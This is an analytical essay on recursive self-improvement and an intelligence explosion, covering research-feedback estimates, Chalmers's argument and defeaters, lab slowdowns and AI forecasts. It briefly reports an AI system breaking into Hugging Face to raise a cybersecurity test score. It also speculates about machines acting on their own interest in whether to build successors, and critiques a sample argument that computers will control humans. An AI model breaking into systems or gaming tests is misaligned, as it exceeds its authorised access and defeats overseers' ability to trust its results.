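In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought estimated the ratio for AI software by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research inputs. They drew on earlier work by researchers at Epoch AI, who put the ratio at about 1.4 for programs that recognize images and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Eth and Davidson concluded that once AI could do all the research, its feedback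 might well outweigh diminishing returns.

These estimates are too close to 1 to settle the matter. Software researchers also had more computing power every year, and some of the progress credited to their ideas may have come from larger experiments. If so, the ratio for ideas alone is lower.

### Whether research labor can replace computing power

That problem leads to Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks. In AI research, the bottleneck could be experiments. A company with a million automated researchers might have a million ideas but only enough chips to test a hundred of them.

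Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how much total research effort would rise if a company added research labor but no computing power. It uses the standard formula and assumes both inputs matter equally at the start.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | no gain | no gain | no gain |
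| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | no limit |

If σ is below 1, fixed computing power limits how far research effort can grow. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find, but Bloom and his colleagues observed them getting harder to find. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that the gains from more labor outweigh this growing difficulty.

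Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, then computing power and researchers are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 with this method.

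They then repeated the analysis, replacing each company's raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, because a realistic experiment needs more computing power as the leading models grow. These experiments had become more expensive relative to salaries, yet companies had spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that researchers can't easily replace experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically no different from zero.

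The same 27 observations therefore support both the best and the worst row of the table, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. Their figures for computing power are also rough, because they took one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The fixed ratio matters most for the second version, because it makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption. A later estimate by Epoch AI suggests that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024, and final training runs 10 percent.

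Evidence from 2026 makes the worst case less likely. If extra labor were useless without extra computing power, AI assistance could hardly have helped Anthropic speed up while its training computation grew no faster than before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR also saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration in the next year. But a doubling of speed is consistent with the row for σ = 0.7 and with the rows below it. The rows differ much more after another few doublings, but that would be late to learn which one is right.

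Data could be a bottleneck too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of the training methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. An AI that is brilliant at designing models would be working on the less productive part of the problem, at least at this small scale. It might also learn to produce better data, for instance by writing practice problems for reinforcement learning, but developers can gain from filtering out bad text only once.

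### The 15 percent threshold

Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In games such as chess and Go, and in weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. Likewise, each tenfold increase in training computation adds about 15 points to the Epoch index.

Linear gains can still feed an explosion if each point makes research faster by a large enough percentage. Nine economists and AI researchers have calculated how large it would have to be. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in human labor or computing power. It requires that

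(return to research) × (research effort gained per point) × (points gained from efficiency) > 1

- The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because they estimate that both efficiency and research effort have been tripling every year.
- The points gained from efficiency come to about 6.5 for each increase by a factor of e, or 2.7. This is the same relationship as 15 points for a tenfold increase.
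- The research effort gained per point is the unknown.

One more point on the index takes roughly 15 percent more efficiency, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. With a return of 1, research effort has to grow by the same percentage to keep progress from slowing. If a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by more than that, progress speeds up by itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would have held at Anthropic if switching to it had made research more than 15 percent more productive.

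To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start. By 2026, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is well short of 15 percent. Averaging 15 percent would have required a more than ninefold gain.

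Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 percent is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because engineers' work is only one part of research. But the 9 percent figure is an average, and the gain per point has been rising. If the first eight points had each brought a 3 percent gain, the last eight would each have needed to bring about 15 percent to reach a fourfold total. The feedback would then already be at the threshold.

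The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list differ. The table varies only this rate and keeps their other assumptions, including that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
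| 3 times (their choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, a gain of 9 percent a point is already enough. That estimate covers every stage of training, while the one Cunningham and colleagues chose covers only pretraining. On the other hand, research effort may have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the gain needed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, and efficiency still only triples, the gain needed rises to 32 percent.

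Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the cost of that process to almost nothing, training will still cost about half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a growth spurt. They also think AI may accelerate first in narrow skills that a computer can check, such as optimizing code, with much less effect on the economy.

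### After the November findings

The September calculation predates both METR's assessment of Anthropic and the OpenAI loss data. Cunningham helped write METR's note on how to interpret the break in the loss data and what further data would help. Davidson, who has built models of this kind since 2023, gives the clearest account of how the Anthropic findings affect the feedback argument. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages, which correspond closely to the terms in the September formula.

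He changed his mind most about how much research labor a better model supplies. At Anthropic, that labor seems to have grown quickly while capability rose by only about two years of progress at the old pace. Cunningham and colleagues put this term at 9 percent, so it is probably higher now than when they wrote, though METR's results can't be converted into a new percentage.

Davidson changed his mind much less about whether extra labor leads to extra progress when computing power is limited. A twofold speedup is evidence against the most extreme bottleneck, but he finds it more plausible that computing power would cap the speedup at several times today's pace, and the findings don't test that. He also became slightly more optimistic about how much progress a given research effort brings. He reasons that if AI didn't cause the speedup, and companies didn't hire or buy chips faster, progress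 must have become easier than people thought.

He concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way". This seems about right. The feedback from AI to AI research is probably real and getting stronger. The best estimates put it near the point where it could sustain itself, but their margins of error are wide enough that it could be above or below that point.

Companies could narrow the uncertainty without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Figures for spending on AI labor would be especially useful because almost none are public.

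## Whether the premises support the conclusion

An argument with true premises can still fail to support its conclusion if a word changes meaning between premises. "Intelligence" and "surpass" are both easy to use inconsistently in this way. So even someone who accepts that machines can match the brain, and that AI research builds on its own results, still has to check whether the conclusion follows.

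### How "intelligence" changes meaning

The following argument sounds reasonable, but it doesn't work.

1. Intelligence is information processing.
2. Computers will process far more information than human brains do.
3. So computers will be far more intelligent than humans.
4. A more intelligent species controls a less intelligent one, as humans control chimpanzees.
5. So computers will control humans.

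The meaning of "intelligence" changes during the argument. In line 1 it is a kind of process, but that line doesn't imply that more of the process makes a better mind. A data center that converts video files processes an enormous amount of information and would fail any reasoning test. In line 3 intelligence means performance on intellectual tasks, and in line 4 it means power over the world, although humans owe much of their power over chimpanzees to accumulated culture.

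The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected to the first of these shifts after hearing Chalmers lecture in New York. Writing on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he complained that the talk began with the growth of computing power and ended with an explosion of intelligence. He wrote that machines were already far faster than the human mind but still nowhere near intelligent. The objection works against forecasts based on hardware, such as Moravec's, but less well against Chalmers, who replied to similar critics that his argument does not depend on equating intelligence with information processing. He said the critics could replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout and the argument would still hold.

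A repaired version keeps one meaning from start to finish.

1. "Intelligence" means how well a system performs a fixed list of tasks, such as those that make up scientific research.
2. People can build machines that perform these tasks as well as humans do.
3. Human performance is not near the limit, and people or machines can improve the method that produced these machines until they perform better.
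4. If there are no defeaters, people and machines will use these abilities.
5. So, if there are no defeaters, machines will outperform humans at these tasks.

In the repaired argument, the claim that intelligence is physical information processing is one reason to believe premise 2 rather than a premise itself. Someone who rejects that claim might still believe premise 2 because of what AI models can already do. The repaired argument also has a narrower conclusion. Concluding that machines will control us requires another premise about how much these abilities would achieve from the machines' actual starting position, and separate evidence for that premise.

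### Which humans, and at which tasks

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between AI that can automate most human tasks, AI that surpasses the brightest people in every field, and AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. Experts use "superintelligence" for either of the last two, which differ greatly. The meaning of "surpass" can therefore shift in two ways, and whether AI has already surpassed us depends on which meaning is used.

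| AI compared with | At some intellectual tasks | At all of them |
|---|---|---|
| An average person | yes, for example ARC-AGI-3 | not yet |
| The best individual | yes, for example chess | not yet |
| Humanity as a whole | yes, for example Erdős's 1946 conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle | not yet |

Good imagines a machine that surpasses "any man" at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, and concludes that it could design better machines than people can. This doesn't follow if people design machines together. It takes a company with thousands of employees and a great many chips to design a leading AI model, and a machine slightly better at design than the company's best engineer would still be worse at it than the company.

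The natural fix is to compare the company's staff with all the copies of the machine that the company can run on its chips. This probably works, since a trained model is easy to copy, but the start of the explosion then depends on the supply of chips as well as on how clever one machine is.

### Multiplying the probabilities

An argument that depends on several premises can be much weaker than any one of them. If someone gives each of four independent premises a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent.

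The premises here are not independent, though. If the brain is a physical machine, it is more likely that engineers can build something equivalent and then improve on it. The correct calculation uses the probability of each premise given the ones before it:

P(all four) = P(1) · P(2 given 1) · P(3 given 1 and 2) · P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

If an argument has four premises, each with a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true depends on how they are related. It is 77 percent if each premise after the first becomes 95 percent likely once the earlier ones are true. It can be as low as 60 percent, if no two premises can fail together, or as high as 90 percent, if they can only fail all together.

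The result of 66 percent is also only a lower limit on the probability of the conclusion, because machines might surpass us even if one of the premises is false. If they would do so in half of the remaining cases, the probability rises to 83 percent. The number of premises depends partly on how the argument is presented. Ten steps at 90 percent each give 35 percent, so a critic can make almost any forecast look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

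The four versions of the argument are alternative routes to the claim that machines will eventually surpass us, so only one needs to succeed. Chalmers reasons this way about emulation and evolution, his two arguments for human-level AI. But all four versions assume that intelligence is physical and that humans are not near its limit. Suppose these two premises are independent and each has a 90 percent chance of being true, so that both hold with a probability of 81 percent. Suppose also that, if both hold, each route has a 70 percent chance of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that at least one route succeeds is then 57 percent with one route and 74 percent with two, but it cannot exceed 81 percent with any number of routes.

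Refuting Kurzweil's law would remove one argument that AI will eventually surpass human intelligence, as well as the basis for his predicted dates, but the other arguments for that conclusion would remain. Refuting a premise that the arguments share would weaken all of them. The claim that intelligence will grow explosively is easier to undermine, because only the self-improvement argument supports it directly.

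### Chalmers's four obstacles

Even if the premises are true, people might be able to build superintelligence but never do so. Chalmers restates his argument in terms of a capacity that amplifies itself and other capacities that increase with it, and he sorts the possible obstacles by which part of the argument they affect.

| Obstacle | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | No capacity keeps amplifying itself | Each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one |
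| Correlation | A capacity amplifies itself, but the ones we care about don't rise with it | AI gets better at programming but not at settling conflicts |
| Situational | Circumstances keep people or machines from using the capacity | A world war, or a lack of energy |
| Motivational | People or machines choose not to use the capacity, or others stop them | A ban on the research |

Only the situational and motivational obstacles are defeaters. A structural obstacle would make Chalmers's conclusion false, while a defeater would prevent superintelligence but leave the conclusion true. Similarly, a strike stops a factory from making cars without removing its capacity to make them, which a factory with no assembly line never had. Chalmers admits that the distinction is unclear for resources. If AI companies ran out of chips for experiments, one could say either that circumstances had stopped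 an intelligence explosion or that the companies had never been able to produce one.

Chalmers considers motivational defeaters, such as a reluctance to build more capable machines, the most likely kind, though far from certain. The machines themselves might be reluctant, either because their designers made them unwilling to build successors or because they worked out that successors would not be in their interest. A machine that valued building better machines might overcome everyone else's reluctance if it came first, but other machines might be able to restrain it if it came later.

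He also discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the US government would probably not prevent the development of superhuman AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies also wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does.

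Competition makes motivational defeaters fragile because they work only if every developer able to build the technology holds back. If five developers could build it and each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding back, the chance of all five holding back would be only about 33 percent. An agreement among them would help by making each developer's choice depend on the others'.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

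AI companies chose to slow down at least twice in 2026. According to Axios, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had to pause model training after an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's delay, which it announced on 30 November, was more clearly voluntary because no incident prompted it.

Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behavior fits what people intend). Dario Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

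*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities. The project's model puts the median delay at only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The delay is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic has postponed one stage of its work while the rest of its research continues. Amodei and Lifland don't really contradict each other here, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead over a competitor in six weeks even if the postponement hardly changes when somebody builds a dangerous system.

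Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model in research on improving later models. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and Lifland have estimated the effect of such rules if companies applied them throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

| Wait after each model | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
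|---|---|---|
| 14 days | full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and that of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | superintelligence comes 37 days later |
| 60 days | about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

A waiting period delays progress by more than its own length because it applies again to every new AI model. According to Gould and Bostock, the delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement doesn't confirm that the model is right.

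The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström once compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he likens the 14-day wait to slowing down to 85 when the driver ought to stop. The AI Futures Project also wants a pause, followed by negotiations with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The West Point group told Chalmers something similar.

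So far, voluntary slowdowns have delayed AI progress by days or weeks, which doesn't change the conclusion that AI will eventually surpass human intelligence. To count as a defeater, a slowdown would have to last and include every capable developer. Forecasters still need to allow for such a slowdown. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This condition serves the same purpose as Chalmers's "absent defeaters".

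### Who has to prove what

Pigliucci thought this condition made the argument empty. If anything that humans or nature might do counts as a defeater, he wrote, the argument amounts to saying that something is true unless something else proves it false. He also complained that Chalmers never defined the levels of AI he discussed, gave no reasons for his premises, and left it to others to prove him wrong.

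This criticism may be fair to the lecture, but it is mostly unfair to the published paper, where Chalmers defines the levels, argues for each premise, and says that not everything that would prevent superintelligence counts as a defeater. His conclusion would be false if well-funded researchers tried for centuries and their machines stayed below the human level, because no defeater would explain the failure. But such a test would take centuries, and the definitions still assume a measure of intelligence that nobody has supplied.

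Pigliucci's complaint about undefined terms fits some current forecasts better. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. Nobody will be able to score that prediction fairly. LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a strict definition that requires AI to outperform the top 10 percent of experts on 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The panel's median forecast for AGI is 2050. Without Benaich's definition, we can't tell how much of the 23-year difference comes from disagreement about AI and how much from different definitions of AGI.

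Pigliucci puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the novel claim. Chalmers puts it on both sides, asking opponents to say which obstacle they expect and advocates to show that there won't be one. Chalmers's rule seems better for people who hold definite views, since "machines will never surpass us" is as large a claim as "machines will". Someone who is undecided has nothing to prove. But governments and companies have to act on some estimate of the probability, and refusing to give one usually means treating the probability as zero.

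Stronger conclusions also need stronger evidence. The claim that AI will eventually surpass human intelligence needs the least, and the claim that it will do so explosively needs the most, which is why Thorstad asked for especially strong evidence.

### What AI researchers expect

People who can't judge the premises themselves may want to rely on experts. The latest large survey of researchers' forecasts is the 2024 edition of one that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. The subtitle of its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

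In a December 2024 survey of researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium problems, a famous set with million-dollar prizes. The writer Benjamin Todd reports this forecast in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though validating the result could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. If the September result holds up, AI took less than two years to do what the median respondent expected to take 30.

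In the 2023 survey, the forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform humans at every possible task if science continued undisrupted. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. For the full automation of labor, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the 50 percent date moved from 2164 to 2116.

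A job consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. Yet the researchers dated these two milestones 69 years apart, and much of that gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that full automation also requires companies to adopt the technology, but Sandkühler and colleagues describe the question as whether occupations could be automated.

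These surveys are decent evidence that people who build AI systems take seriously the prospect that AI will surpass humans. The predicted dates deserve little weight, because they depend on how the question is phrased and can shift by decades within a year. Publishing at a leading conference shows that someone is good at AI research, which is a different skill from forecasting.

The most relevant evidence on recursive self-improvement comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a study based on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But in 16 of the interviews, researchers raised technical doubts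 about explosive growth. Limited computing power came up in 11 interviews, and many participants expected AI to have more trouble coming up with good research ideas than carrying them out.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People in the companies said they had watched one objection after another fail, and some academics said the companies have investors to impress. One participant said that a university researcher who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. Both cultures probably distort people's judgment in opposite directions.

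The proportions in this study mean little, and it is most useful for the reasons participants gave. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. The researchers found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They also defined an intelligence explosion as leading to exponential growth, so a participant who expected one wasn't necessarily predicting growth faster than exponential.

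### The record of forecasts

The heads of AI companies expect human-level AI sooner than the surveys do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human mental abilities, within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg, who co-wrote the Legg and Hutter definition, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

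Both men can see unpublished results, and both gain if investors share their confidence. Company leaders' forecasts have recently been more accurate than most, so these two don't deserve a heavy discount. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders were only a little too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

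| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
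| Most forecasters: no large effect on economic output or employment yet | correct |

If the same correction applied to Hassabis's forecast, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and 2035. The correction may not apply, because a leader who is nearly right about the next six months could be badly wrong about a more distant and more vaguely defined goal. The last row of the table is another reason for caution, since people underestimated what AI would be able to do but were about right on how little it would have changed the economy by now.

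In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33 percent on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. A more accurate group of forecasters, who were about right on benchmark scores for 2025, gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every mental task. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls it naive to conclude that they are right about 2030 as well. That caution is sensible, but a record of accurate short-range forecasts is the best qualification anyone has, and for the next year or two these forecasters deserve more weight than the large surveys.

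Earlier predictions, by contrast, tended to be too optimistic. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Chalmers describes the history of AI as a series of optimistic predictions by the pioneers of each new method, followed by disappointment. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. In more than a third, the expected date was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. The experts' predictions were similar to both those of non-experts and earlier ones that had already failed.

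The failed predictions are good evidence that experts haven't known when human-level AI would come, and so a good reason to distrust any narrow range of dates. They are weaker evidence that experts are still too optimistic. Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed was too early, and nobody can identify the ones that are too late, so the list of failures would look the same even the day before it arrived. Current forecasters can also measure progress on many tasks where machines approach or exceed human performance, which Simon couldn't do.

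Expert forecasts are not independent of the other evidence either. Before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project saw a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Afterwards, Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts to 2027. The new forecasts are not a second piece of evidence for anyone who has already taken METR's findings into account.
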